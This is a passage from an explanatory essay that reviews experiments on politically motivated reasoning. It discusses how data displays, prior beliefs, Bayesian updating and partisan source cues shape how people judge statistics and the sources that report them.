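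Climate change may also be unusual, because few scientific questions have a party position for an informed person to learn. Even experiments on climate change disagree. Nurse and Grant found motivated numeracy in Australia, but a 2024 study by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, which Yu and Opfer cite, did not find it.

### Whether a clearer display helps

Concordant results help people at every level of numeracy, so something other than superior skill at defending one's side must explain most of the gap. Perhaps comparing the rates takes more effort than most people want to make in an online survey, so they answer with what they already believe. If so, the gap should shrink when the table is easier to read. A clearer display should make little difference if people instead see the answer and resist it.

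Baker and colleagues tested easier tables, which used round figures and included totals for each row and column. In one easy version, according to Gustafsson and colleagues, the top row had 20 cases against 10 and the bottom row had 15 against 15. People made fewer mistakes on the easier tables, but the political gap barely changed.

Gustafsson and colleagues object that it was still up to participants to realize that they should compare proportions, and then to work them out. That is true, but in all of Baker's tables participants could get the right answer by looking only at the top row (20 against 10). In the original experiment this shortcut always failed. Baker's participants therefore gave politically convenient wrong answers even when the shortcut would have given them the right one. Some may have ignored the table or answered from their general opinion of the policy, but difficult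 arithmetic is not a good explanation for their errors.

Yu and Opfer replaced the table with number lines, which teachers use to help children understand fractions. Participants saw two lines of equal length, one for the cities with a ban and one for those without. On each line, green marked the share of cities where crime fell and red the share where it rose, so participants could compare the rates by eye. Accuracy was 56 percent with the lines and 43 percent with the table. Yu and Opfer describe this in the abstract as "75 percent greater accuracy", but accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, and 75 percent is the increase in the odds of a correct answer.

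The lines helped people whether or not the data suited their politics, and they helped as much with the skin cream data as with the gun data. They did not reduce the bias toward results that people already believed. But 44 percent of people misread the display, so this result doesn't show whether the bias would persist if nearly everyone understood the data.

People who saw the lines first did somewhat better on a table afterward (50 percent correct) than people who began with the table (43 percent). Yu and Opfer see this as a sign that the lines might teach people to read tables. But the second problem used the same data as the first, and no group saw two tables in a row, so the gain could have come from practice.

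Gustafsson and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, in two experiments with about a thousand British residents each. The political table was about whether support for Islamic extremism had gone up or down in German towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. Instead of party, the researchers used a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures support for tradition, obedience and harsh punishment. They analyzed only the roughly one-third of participants who scored especially high or low. Everyone answered first with the plain table and then again with help.

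In the first experiment, the help was a paragraph that explained the calculation step by step. It even gave the results, so that a participant who read it would learn that support for extremism had increased in 75 percent of the towns with relaxed rules and 84 percent of the others. Overall accuracy rose from 53 to 63 percent, but the bias fell only slightly. In the second experiment the researchers printed the percentages inside the table, next to the counts. Accuracy rose from 51 to 72 percent, and the bias fell much further:

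| Participants in the second experiment | Correct answer | Plain table | Table with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | Extremism rose (concordant) | 64% | 64% |
| High authoritarianism | Extremism fell (discordant) | 31% | 62% |
| Low authoritarianism | Extremism fell (concordant) | 66% | 87% |
| Low authoritarianism | Extremism rose (discordant) | 47% | 74% |

Among highly authoritarian participants, the gap fell from 33 points to 2. All of the improvement came from people shown the unwelcome result, twice as many of whom now read it correctly. Among participants low in authoritarianism, the gap fell from 19 points to 13. Each figure in the table comes from only about 40 to 50 people, so the gaps have margins of error of roughly 20 points. The remaining 13-point gap could therefore be due to chance, and the drop to 2 could overstate how well the percentages worked.

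Everyone in these experiments also saw the problem twice, and no group saw it a second time without help, so some people might have corrected themselves anyway. The first experiment partly addresses this, because its participants also took a second look, with the same percentages in a paragraph, and their bias changed little. Being able to find the percentages without reading through a paragraph seems to have mattered a great deal.

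Ballarini and Sloman had seen a similar contrast among their students. Some of their problems used scatterplots, in which each case is a dot and the overall slope shows whether two things rise together. Almost everyone read these correctly: 95 percent did so on police stop-and-frisk searches and 91 percent on immigration and violent crime. The direction of each plot's slope was random, so about half of these overwhelmingly liberal students must have seen a conclusion they disliked. They made so few errors that there was little room for a political gap.

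They also showed students the competing interpretations of the data, including both shortcuts and the correct comparison, and asked which was best before the students answered. The gap between welcome and unwelcome results fell from 25 points to 3 among numerate students and from 26 to 11 among the others. The numerate students' overall accuracy rose from 43 to 68 percent. Accuracy among the less numerate fell from 28 to 13 percent, so their smaller gap partly reflects wrong answers on both kinds of problem.

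These results suggest that a good part of the gap on difficult tables comes from people falling back on their existing opinions, and that they do so more from lack of effort than from lack of ability. If ability were the problem, numerate people should have done this less, but Stagnaro and colleagues found the same gap among them. In Gustafsson's first experiment, participants only had to read a paragraph, without calculating anything, and many apparently didn't read it. Among the numerate participants, 68 percent got the prayer-room table right, compared with 89 percent for the skin cream table, while the less numerate did about equally badly on both. Numerate people may be as willing as anyone else to skip the calculation when they already have an opinion.

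Nobody yet knows how large that part is. The printed percentages removed nearly all of the gap in one group, while Baker's easier tables removed almost none of it across four political topics. The fallback account also doesn't explain where the beliefs came from. A person may hold them out of loyalty to a group or because of something they once read.

Official statistics seldom require arithmetic this hard, but many come with a range of uncertainty, which gives readers some freedom to choose which values to believe. In a study by Dieckmann and colleagues, described by Gustafsson and colleagues, people saw a forecast that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. People who favored gun rights tended to think the higher numbers were at least as likely as the lower ones, while people less favorable to guns thought the lower numbers were more likely. The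 difference between the groups became much smaller when the researchers added a graphic showing that values near the middle were the most likely.

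## Telling a motive from a prior belief

Suppose two people trust a crime bureau equally until it reports that violent crime rose last year, and afterward one trusts it much more than the other. Both may have reasoned correctly, without caring what the answer was, if they started with different beliefs about crime. The gap in trust therefore doesn't prove that politics distorted either person's judgment.

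A prior belief alone can lead someone to distrust a source, because a report is evidence about its source as well as about the world. An adult who steps on a bathroom scale and reads 20 kilograms will decide that the scale is broken and trust it less the next day. Someone who feels sure that crime fell has a similar, though much weaker, reason to doubt a bureau that reports a rise.

### How trust can divide without a motive

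Kahan's arithmetic for updating a belief takes it as given how much a report is worth. When people are unsure whether a source is reliable, they have to work that out at the same time as whether crime rose. Let *p* be the probability a person gives to a rise in crime before the report, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the share of the time that a reliable source is right. An unreliable source is right half the time, like a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, once the source has reported a rise, the probability that it is reliable becomes:

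r × [ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)] ÷ { r × [ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)] + 0.5 × (1 − r) }

The part in square brackets is the chance that a reliable source would report a rise. An unreliable source reports a rise half the time regardless of what happened, so trust goes up if the chance in brackets is above one half and down if it is below.

Imagine that both people think the source is 70 percent likely to be reliable, and that a reliable source is right 90 percent of the time. One of them, the believer, starts out 80 percent sure that crime rose. The other, the doubter, puts the chance at 20 percent. The believer therefore expects a reliable source to report a rise 74 percent of the time, and the doubter only 26 percent of the time. Before the report, they would have given these probabilities to the four ways in which a report of a rise could come about:

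| Source | Crime | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Rose | 50.4% | 12.6% |
| Reliable | Did not rise | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Unreliable | Rose | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Unreliable | Did not rise | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Total | | 66.8% | 33.2% |

Once the report arrives, only these four possibilities are left. The source is reliable in 51.8 of the believer's 66.8 points, so the believer's trust rises from 70 percent to about 78. It is reliable in 18.2 of the doubter's 33.2 points, so the doubter's trust falls to about 55 percent. The rows in which crime rose make up about 93 percent of the believer's points and 47 percent of the doubter's, and these shares are their new degrees of belief that crime rose.

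Their trust has moved in opposite directions, but both now think a rise in crime is more likely than before, and the gap between their estimates has narrowed from 60 points to about 46. Both multiplied their odds by about 3.5. Kahan's sign of motivated reasoning is a multiplier that depends on which side the evidence helps, and neither of them shows it.

If the same source then publishes a finding on an unrelated subject, the believer will multiply the odds by about 4.3 and the doubter by only 2.6, because the believer now trusts the source more. A researcher who met them at this point would see two people giving the same evidence different weight, and could easily mistake this for political bias.

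### The objection to the standard experiments

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two common kinds of experiment often fail to separate political motives from prior beliefs. In outcome-switching experiments, such as Kahan's gun-control table, participants read about a study whose methods stay the same while its conclusion either suits their politics or does not. In party-cue experiments, the information stays the same but appears to be backed by a friendly or an opposing source.

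In both cases, researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. To attribute a difference in answers to a political motive, they must assume that the assignment affected the answers only through that motive, which statisticians call the excludability assumption. Tappin and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails because the assignment also changes other things that affect reasoning.

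For example, a researcher could gather a large group of people who already believe crime has risen, then tell a randomly chosen half that the source had found a rise and the other half that it had found none. The first half would rate the source 78 percent likely to be reliable, and the second half 55 percent. The assigned finding would cause this 23-point gap, but only by agreeing or disagreeing with what these people already believed, since none of them has a motive.

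Prior beliefs can also affect how people read a table. As Kahan and colleagues themselves suggested, someone who expects gun bans to fail has reason to recheck a first impression that a ban worked, whether that expectation comes from party loyalty or from years of reading about crime.

Partisans usually believe the things they would like to be true, so when they readily accept a welcome finding, the reason could be either their wishes or their prior beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues, citing work by the political scientists Druckman and McGrath, call this an observational equivalence problem.

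*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves a mathematical version of the objection. In its model, for every person with a directional motive there is an unbiased person with a different prior belief who would respond identically to any evidence. Suppose one voter has heard nothing about crime but puts the odds of a rise at 4 to 1 out of wishful thinking, and another has reached the same odds from good evidence. After the source in the example reports a rise, both will put the odds at about 14 to 1, so nobody could tell them apart from their responses to the news.

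Under this model, researchers cannot detect a motive by comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to information. A motive could still be present even if their responses fit Bayes' rule.

Kahan replies that people may appear to judge evidence by their prior beliefs, but that the connection is "spurious" because the wish to protect an identity produced both the belief and the judgment. The philosophers Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre discuss this reply in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* If he is right, a researcher who statistically removes the effect of prior beliefs also removes part of the effect of identity. But supporting his reply requires evidence of where the beliefs came from, which an experiment that begins with adults who already hold them does not provide.

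### The philosophers' objection to motivated numeracy

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that people who cannot make sense of a table may fall back on a strong prior belief, so poor comprehension could also explain why they do better when the answer suits them. Kahan tried to rule out that explanation with the numeracy effect, the finding that this gap in performance is wider among numerate people.

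To support their claim that the effect involves no motivated reasoning, they check each step of Kahan's explanation for a point at which anyone gives evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits their identity. They find no such point when a numerate reader checks an unwelcome first impression and gets the answer right, because she calculates just as she would for the skin cream and gives the evidence the weight it deserves.

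They also think Kahan has not fully explained why the same reader stops when she likes her first impression. On his account, she has no reason to continue because she sees no threat. But the skin-cream version posed no threat either, and many numerate people still did the calculation, so something else must stop them when the subject is guns.

The philosopher Neil Levy has suggested that numerate people recognize the threatening answer and choose not to use their skill. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reply that people can't see that answer in the table until they have done the calculation. They think it more likely that people avoid calculating on a sensitive subject because they are afraid of what they might find. This would be a motive for not reasoning, and less numerate people could act on it too.

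They conclude that the numeracy effect, if it works as Kahan says, does not favor identity protection over explanations that involve no motive. They do not think it supports the Science Comprehension Thesis either, because that theory predicts no such effect. Their argument also does not show that a reader who stops early is rational. Some philosophers hold that people are at fault for keeping a belief when they could easily have found the evidence against it, and the shortcuts may also be too unreliable to justify a belief.

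The argument applies only to the mechanism Kahan proposed. Numerate people who worked out the unwelcome answer and then explained it away would still be doing what he calls motivated reasoning. Because the numeracy effect has replicated poorly, the more important question is why people in general do better when the correct answer is welcome. *Bayesian or biased?* examined the effect of skill by comparing people's beliefs after they saw new information with those of an unbiased Bayesian. More analytic people came closer to that standard and showed little sign of being more politically biased.

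### A message that should not change anyone's trust

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to study motives without knowing where people's beliefs came from. In the crime example, the doubter loses trust because the report is surprising. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) gave each participant a message that, by their own account, was no more surprising than its opposite.

In one question, Thaler told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Participants had to give the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below, which is the median of their beliefs. Thaler rewarded guesses so that the median was the best answer to give.

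Participants then saw a message saying that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from a randomly chosen source, either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants were not told which source it was and had to estimate the chance that it was True News. They earned more, on average, by answering honestly.

Suppose a participant guesses 60. The message "greater than" will come from True News if the true rate is above 60 and from Fake News if it is below 60. The participant has just said that these two cases are equally likely, so the message is equally likely to come from either source and gives no reason to trust its source more or less. This is the same as setting *p* at 50 percent in the formula for the crime bureau, which leaves trust at 70 percent whatever the source reports. Someone who guessed 40 would get a message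 about 40, which would be equally uninformative to them.

Thaler assumed that Republicans would prefer a high murder rate under Obama and Democrats a low one, and made similar assumptions about eight other political topics, including climate change, refugees and gun laws. He ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018 and kept the 987 people who passed attention and comprehension checks. About 64 percent preferred the Democratic Party and 27 percent the Republican Party. He left those with no preference out of most of the analysis.

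Participants thought that messages favorable to their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than unfavorable ones (standard error 0.6). The average rating for all political messages was 57 percent, so favorable messages were rated at roughly 62 percent and unfavorable ones at 53. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, and participants trusted those messages less than favorable ones but more than unfavorable ones. They seem to have overtrusted welcome messages and undertrusted unwelcome ones. A second experiment a year later, with new participants, gave the same main results.

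People also trusted false political messages more than true ones, by 6 points. Thaler attributes this to their earlier guesses, which were already wrong in the direction they preferred. A Republican who has overestimated the murder rate will hear from Fake News that the rate is even higher, which is welcome but false, and from True News that it is lower.

Half of the participants could revise their guesses after seeing the message. They were more likely to follow a message that favored their party, but this difference almost disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted each message. So they seem to have moved toward conclusions they liked mainly because they trusted the source more.

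The design depends on people reporting their medians correctly, and even a small error could be mistaken for a motive. A Republican might guess 60 but really think there is a 55 percent chance that the murder rate is higher. If he considers the two sources equally likely, he should put the chance of True News at 55 percent after "greater than" and 45 percent after "less than". That 10-point gap is as large as the one Thaler found, but it comes from the misreported median rather than a motive.

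This would explain the results only if people's initial guesses were less favorable to their party than their real beliefs. Thaler considers several ways this could have happened. If people had shifted their guesses toward what most others think, a similar pattern should have appeared on the neutral questions, but it did not. People might also have thought harder about a question after seeing the message and remembered more that favored their side. They spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). That gives no sign of uneven effort, but it does not show what they were thinking about.

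Some participants may also have ignored the definition of Fake News and imagined a source hostile to their party, which would have given them good reason to suspect unfavorable messages. Thaler uses the revised guesses to argue that this cannot explain the main result, but says the data are too imprecise to rule out that some participants did this.

Even if Thaler has isolated a motive, it may not be the wish to protect a group identity. Participants also trusted messages more when the messages said they had outscored other people, which suggests that the same process applies to any flattering conclusion. The sources also had no history or reputation, whereas people can judge a real statistical agency by its record, which sometimes gives them good reason to distrust it.

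### Teams without a history

Giving people a new identity is a more direct way to test the effect of identity. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, did this in two experiments with 1,411 American adults. Democrats and Republicans follow different news and know different facts, so their judgments could differ because of what they know. Groups formed at random should know the same things on average.

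The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which some participants took a fake personality test that appeared to place them on Team Spain or Team Greece, while others got no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true. Some statements flattered Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others flattered Greece.

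The researchers separated two reasons why someone might accept a false statement. The person may be bad at distinguishing true statements from false ones, or may have a low threshold for acceptance and say "true" without being very sure. Two people who know the same amount about Nobel Prizes can still differ in how much doubt they tolerate before calling a claim false. Participants had a lower threshold for statements that favored their own team, although the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

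Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that belonging to a side can itself affect what people accept, because team membership was random. It is also a better answer to the prior-belief objection than Thaler's experiment, because it does not rely on people describing their own beliefs accurately.

The team experiment fits Kahan's theory less well than the phrase "identity protection" suggests, because nobody on Team Spain stood to lose friends, reputation or work by disagreeing. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm (PMRP)*, Kahan writes that few people define themselves by ideology, and he treats political outlook as a stand-in for the groups people have real ties to. The experiment may instead have found a general habit of favoring one's own side, which doesn't depend on a social penalty for disagreeing.

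Participants may also have guessed that they were supposed to support their team and done so. A lower threshold for saying "true" does not show that they would have relied on the claim when being wrong had consequences. And because the experiment removed differences in knowledge by design, it cannot show how much those differences contribute to disagreement between real parties.

### Changing the order of the evidence

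Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, consider Thaler's design unusually sharp but note that people rarely get information in that form. For a test that would work with ordinary political material, they used another property of Bayes' rule, that the order of the evidence should not matter. Doubling the odds and then tripling them gives the same result as tripling and then doubling them.

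Researchers showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans six real ballot proposals, such as a 2024 plan for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had politicians from both parties on each side, so the researchers could truthfully show Democrats supporting it and Republicans opposing it, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposal, either before or after seeing the politicians' positions.

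Party loyalty can affect how people read an argument only if they already know their party's position. An endorsement from their own party should therefore have a larger effect when it comes before the argument. Its effect was instead about one point smaller on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.249). Endorsements had a strong effect in either order, more than twice that of a favorable argument, but relying on them could be reasonable if people think their party usually supports good policies.

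In a second study, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and told participants which side of a proposal they would have to argue. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favor were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent. The researchers conclude that people engage in motivated reasoning mainly when they are preparing to argue, and less when they are evaluating a policy.

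This makes it less likely that a party label alone distorts everything a person reads afterward. But proposals with backers in both parties are unlikely to be important to anyone's political identity, so the result may not extend to gun control or climate change. Little and Nunnari also acknowledge that their test cannot detect a motive whose only effect was to shape a person's prior beliefs. Such a motive could influence the results of Kahan's experiment without producing an order effect.

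### Measuring wishes and beliefs separately

Another approach is to ask people about both their wishes and their beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of an invented study, which only some of them did knowing its results. Both their wishes and their beliefs contributed to biased ratings. Stagnaro and colleagues also tried to account for prior beliefs in their large table experiment.

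However, asking people separately what they want and what they believe may not separate the causes of their answers. Hutmacher and colleagues consider such designs a step in the right direction, but point out that people may say a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they sincerely think it works. The researchers think it plausible that most bias combines motive and prior belief.

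Experiments cannot settle when it is irrational to treat unwelcome evidence more critically. One view is that people usually have reasons for their political outlook, so they may fairly expect to find more mistakes in a study that contradicts it. Another is that the quality of a study's methods has nothing to do with its result. Bayes' rule does not resolve this, because it specifies how to use a prior belief, not whether the belief was justified. Someone who became 80 percent sure that crime rose after reading only sources that said so will carry that mistake into the next judgment, even if they apply the rule correctly.

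The distinction still matters in practice, because more evidence can persuade the doubter in the crime example. If the source reports the same rise again from independent data, the doubter's belief in it goes from 47 to 66 percent, and trust in the source recovers from 55 to 61 percent. After a third such report, trust reaches 73 percent, which is above its starting level. If a person gave no weight to unwelcome reports, their belief in the rise would stay at 20 percent however many arrived.

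But people who remain unpersuaded may still have no motive for doubting the reports. The doubter assumed that an unreliable source makes random mistakes. Someone else might assume that an unreliable agency always reports a rise, perhaps because the politicians who control it want one. To that person, each new report looks like what a controlled agency would publish. With the same starting figures, their trust falls to 38 percent after one report and to 25 percent after three, while their belief that crime rose stays near 40 percent.

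## The same claim from a friendly or an opposing source

People usually get a statistic from a source they may already trust or dislike, such as a president's spokesman, a newspaper or an agency. To measure how much the source matters, researchers run party-cue experiments, which keep the claim the same and randomly vary who appears to stand behind it. Because the wording doesn't change, it can't explain why Democrats might accept a claim from a Democrat but doubt it from a Republican.

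As Tappin and colleagues argue, such experiments can show that a source cue matters without showing why. If participants see only a friendly or an opposing name, researchers can't tell whether the friendly name raised trust or the opposing name lowered it. To tell these effects apart, some participants have to see the claim with no name.

### The same agency under two presidents

The Bureau of Labor Statistics was using the same methods when the unemployment rate became "very real" in 2017; only the president had changed. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, based an experiment on a similar case. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first presidency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed farmers to spray citrus trees with streptomycin, an antibiotic that doctors also use, to manage a disease that was ruining Florida's orange groves. Public interest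 groups sued. Under Joe Biden, the EPA defended the decision in court with the same scientific evidence, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the defense to either administration.

In the spring of 2024 they recruited 5,566 Democrats through Prolific, an online survey platform that had too few Republicans for a study of this size. Everyone read about the disease and the spraying. A fifth, the control group, read nothing about the dispute. The others read the opponents' arguments, including the risk that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics, and then the EPA's defense. Half of them read that the defense came from the EPA under Biden and half that it came from the EPA under Trump, with a photograph of the president. The defense was a verbal claim about risk, in five statements from the agency's scientists.

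| | Control group | EPA under Biden | EPA under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the spraying to stay legal | 46.9% | 28.6% | 21.1% |
| Trust in the EPA's evaluation (index) | Not asked | 0.56 | −0.55 |
| Share of a $1 bonus donated to an opposing charity | 34.8% | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| Cash value placed on an $8 orange juice gift card | $1.64 | $1.61 | $1.69 |

Support for the spraying was 7.5 percentage points lower when the defense came from the Trump-era agency, a drop of 26 percent. Trust in the agency's evaluation was 0.37 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of the Biden group trusted the evaluation more than the average member of the Trump group did. Two of the four questions in the trust index were about the opponents, such as whether they were scaremongering, so the index does not measure trust in the agency alone.

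The Trump group also gave 15 percent more of their bonus, about five cents, to an organization campaigning against the spraying. The researchers had described the organization as nonpartisan, so people had little reason to see the gift as a contribution to their party.

At least three days later, the researchers invited the participants who drank orange juice to take what looked like an unrelated survey about grocery shopping. To measure how much each person valued the juice, they offered choices between a gift card for orange juice and various amounts of cash. The Trump group valued it no less than the Biden group, and the sample was large enough to rule out a drop of more than about five cents. Occasional drinkers valued it slightly less and frequent drinkers slightly more, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

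The researchers also asked a random 15 percent of participants about their plans to buy citrus products. In this group, people who had read about the Trump-era agency rated their worry about the health effects about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale, but did not plan to buy less. Perhaps they saw antibiotic resistance as a public danger that their own shopping would not change. They may also have been more willing to express distrust than to act on it. That would follow from Kahan's argument about incentives, because a wrong belief about what is safe to drink could harm a person, unlike a wrong opinion about a regulation.

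Participants knew little about the spraying beforehand (their average familiarity rating was 15 on a scale from 0 to 100), so many probably had no party position to defend until they saw the president's name. People in the Biden group guessed that 52 percent of Democrats supported the spraying, and people in the Trump group guessed 34 percent. This fits the theory of identity protection, in which people need to know where their group stands before they can conform. But Democrats might also have suspected Trump's appointees of pressuring the agency's scientists, which would be a reason to discount the defense whatever other Democrats thought. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Biden was also president at the time of the survey, so his EPA's defense may have seemed more up to date.

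The effect does not seem to come from the EPA's reputation, because it was much the same when the text mentioned only "the relevant regulatory agency." Learning about the risks, even alongside a reassuring defense from a friendly administration, lowered support far more than changing the president's name did. Support in the control group, which Burnitt and colleagues gave as 46.9 percent in an earlier version of the paper, was 18 points higher than in the Biden group. Because the control group read neither side's arguments, we can't use it to tell whether Biden's name raised trust or Trump's lowered it.

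People often get the same cue from television. Burnitt and colleagues searched transcripts of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC from 2009 to 2024 for mentions of twenty federal agencies. Of the segments that mentioned an agency's regulations, 37 percent also mentioned a presidential administration. For the EPA, the figure was 53 percent. For the Department of Labor, which includes the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was 41 percent for segments about regulation and 25 percent for the rest.

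### Statements with and without Trump's name

*Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017) included the missing comparison, a version with no source. In November 2015, when Trump was one of many candidates for the Republican nomination, the researchers collected four true and four false statements he had made during the campaign. The false statements included the claim that vaccines cause autism, and the true ones included a number, the $2 trillion that the United States had spent on the war in Iraq. Some of the 1,776 participants saw all eight statements with Trump's name, and the others saw them with no name. Everyone rated how true each statement was on a scale from 0 to 10.

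Attaching Trump's name to statements made his Republican supporters believe both true and false statements more, and made Democrats believe both less. Among Republicans who did not support him, it had no detectable effect on belief in the false statements and reduced belief in the true ones. Sharing his party was therefore not enough to make them find him credible.

Democrats doubted Trump even when he made a true statement that liberals might be expected to welcome, such as one about the cost of the Iraq war. They seem to have judged that claim by who made it rather than by whether they liked the conclusion. Swire and colleagues say this could be a bias like that of Trump's supporters, or a reasonable response to a politician whose statements had often been wrong.

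Trump's name affected belief fairly weakly compared with what people already thought. For the false statements, differences between the three political groups explained about 13 percent of the variation in belief, while differences in how those groups reacted to his name explained about 4 percent. Each figure excludes variation explained by the other influences. Trump's supporters were therefore more inclined to believe the false claims even when they didn't know he had made them.

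Participants then read short explanations of which statements were true, based on nonpartisan sources including the Bureau of Labor Statistics. All three groups moved substantially toward the truth. A week later they had partly gone back to their earlier beliefs, and this forgetting affected their accuracy much more than Trump's name did. His supporters believed his false statements less after the corrections, but their intention to vote for him hardly changed. Accepting a correction seems to have been easy for them because they could still support him.

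*Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* (Clayton, Davis and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the news outlet made less difference than Trump's name. In July 2017, 3,932 people read a short article about the health care bills then before Congress, under a CNN header, a Fox News header or no header. Some versions correctly reported that young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until they turned 26. Others falsely reported that they would lose it at 18. The false claim was a verbal one about a bill's contents, although it depended on a number. Participants rated its accuracy on a four-point scale.

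People who had read the false version were much more likely to believe it, whatever their party, and the header had little effect. Democrats rated the false claim 0.2 points less accurate when it came from Fox News than when it had no source, but the difference between their response and that of Republicans was not statistically significant.

Clayton and colleagues chose a part of the bills that both parties liked, so that opinions about the policy would not interfere. That made the test cleaner, but it also left nobody with much identity to protect by rejecting the claim. A network is also only loosely connected to a party. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have taken the accuracy question as a check on whether they had read the article, though they cite research suggesting this is not a serious problem.

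Other experiments with news labels have had mixed results. In one that Clayton and colleagues describe, participants thought the same transcript about the 2004 election was more favorable to George W. Bush when it was labeled as coming from Fox News than when it was labeled as coming from CNN. In another, adding the name of a mainstream outlet to false headlines did not change how accurate people thought the headlines were. In a third, liberals found corrections of political falsehoods equally persuasive from Fox News and the more liberal network MSNBC, while conservatives were less persuaded when a liberal think tank made the correction on MSNBC. People may more readily suspect an opposing outlet of bias than disbelieve a specific fact it reports.

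### Charts and graphs

Official figures often reach the public as charts, but few of these experiments have used charts. For *Data is Personal*, Peck, Ayuso and El-Etr (2019) took ten printed charts about drug use and overdoses to a farmers market, a construction site and a university in rural Pennsylvania. They asked 42 people to rank the charts by usefulness, then told them each chart's source and asked whether they wanted to change the order.

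Twenty-five people kept their rankings after learning the charts' sources. Nine of them said the source was irrelevant, and three said they trusted all the sources equally. One participant said that "information is information no matter from where it comes from." Of the 17 people who changed their rankings, eight moved up a chart from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, a government body, and eight moved up one from Drexel University. A chart of overdose deaths from the government's National Vital Statistics System was also among the charts most often moved up, so knowing the source tended to help the official charts.

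Politics affected how participants ranked three charts, which came from The New York Times, the far-right news site Breitbart and the medical cannabis company AgriMed. Liberals tended to move the Breitbart and AgriMed charts down. Few people objected to government sources for political reasons, but one very conservative participant said of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which runs the vital statistics system, "I don't trust the CDC. I believe they hide stuff."

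These results come from only 17 people and concern usefulness rather than truth. Peck and colleagues also never attributed the same chart to two different publishers. They looked at whether people changed their rankings after learning the source, and some may have been reluctant to revise a ranking they had just given. People might have ranked the charts differently if they had seen the names first. Education may also matter, since 13 of the people who kept their rankings had no education beyond high school, compared with only one of those who changed them.

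Akin, Hardy and Jamieson (2020), in *Countering Identity-protective Responses to Climate Change Data*, ran a more controlled test with a single graph of global temperatures by year. Some people saw only the graph. Others also read a description of the findings by either a NASA spokesperson or President Obama. Both liberals and conservatives showed signs of identity protection when deciding whether to accept the findings. The tendency was weaker when people looked closely at the graph in a setting that encouraged accuracy rather than partisanship.

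This resembles the improvement that Gustafsson and colleagues saw when they printed percentages inside a table. People seem to rely less on their politics when they can see the answer and have a reason to look for it. But the contrast between NASA and Obama isn't purely political, because a NASA spokesperson also represents scientific expertise. Comparing a Democratic politician with a Republican one would better isolate the effect of party.

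### Speaking against one's own side

A politician can also say something that their own party would rather not hear. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* describes an experiment in which 1,341 people read a statement denying climate change. In most cases a correction followed, explaining that scientists broadly agree that human activity is changing the climate. The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs randomly attributed the correction to Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan scientists. The corrections were verbal claims, and the researchers measured what people believed. Corrections from Republicans were the most effective overall, ahead of those from scientists, and they reduced the gap between the parties.

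Democrats did not respond best to fellow Democrats, as they would have if people simply trusted their own side. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, suggest that a Republican who accepts climate science is persuasive because doing so is rare and politically risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, called for action on climate change and lost his party's primary in 2010. People may also pay more attention to a politician who breaks with the party.

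The same reasoning applies to a statistic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president's allies praise a good jobs figure 95 percent of the time when it is accurate and 80 percent of the time when it is wrong. Their praise is then only about 1.2 times as likely for an accurate figure as for a wrong one. Suppose also that the president's opponents publicly accept the figure 20 percent of the time when it is accurate and 2 percent of the time when it is wrong, which makes their acceptance ten times as likely for an accurate figure. A voter who began at even odds should be about 54 percent sure the figure is accurate after hearing the allies praise it, or about 91 percent sure after hearing an opponent accept it instead.

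Voters who understand the politicians' incentives learn almost nothing from praise by the president's allies, because the allies would have given it anyway. This is true even of voters who support the president. But voters who are protecting an identity should find the allies more convincing if the allies are on their own side, however predictable the praise is.

An unexpected source can also reduce trust. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials relied on models that projected how many people would fall ill. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, which they reported in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). Criticism of the models from Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans.

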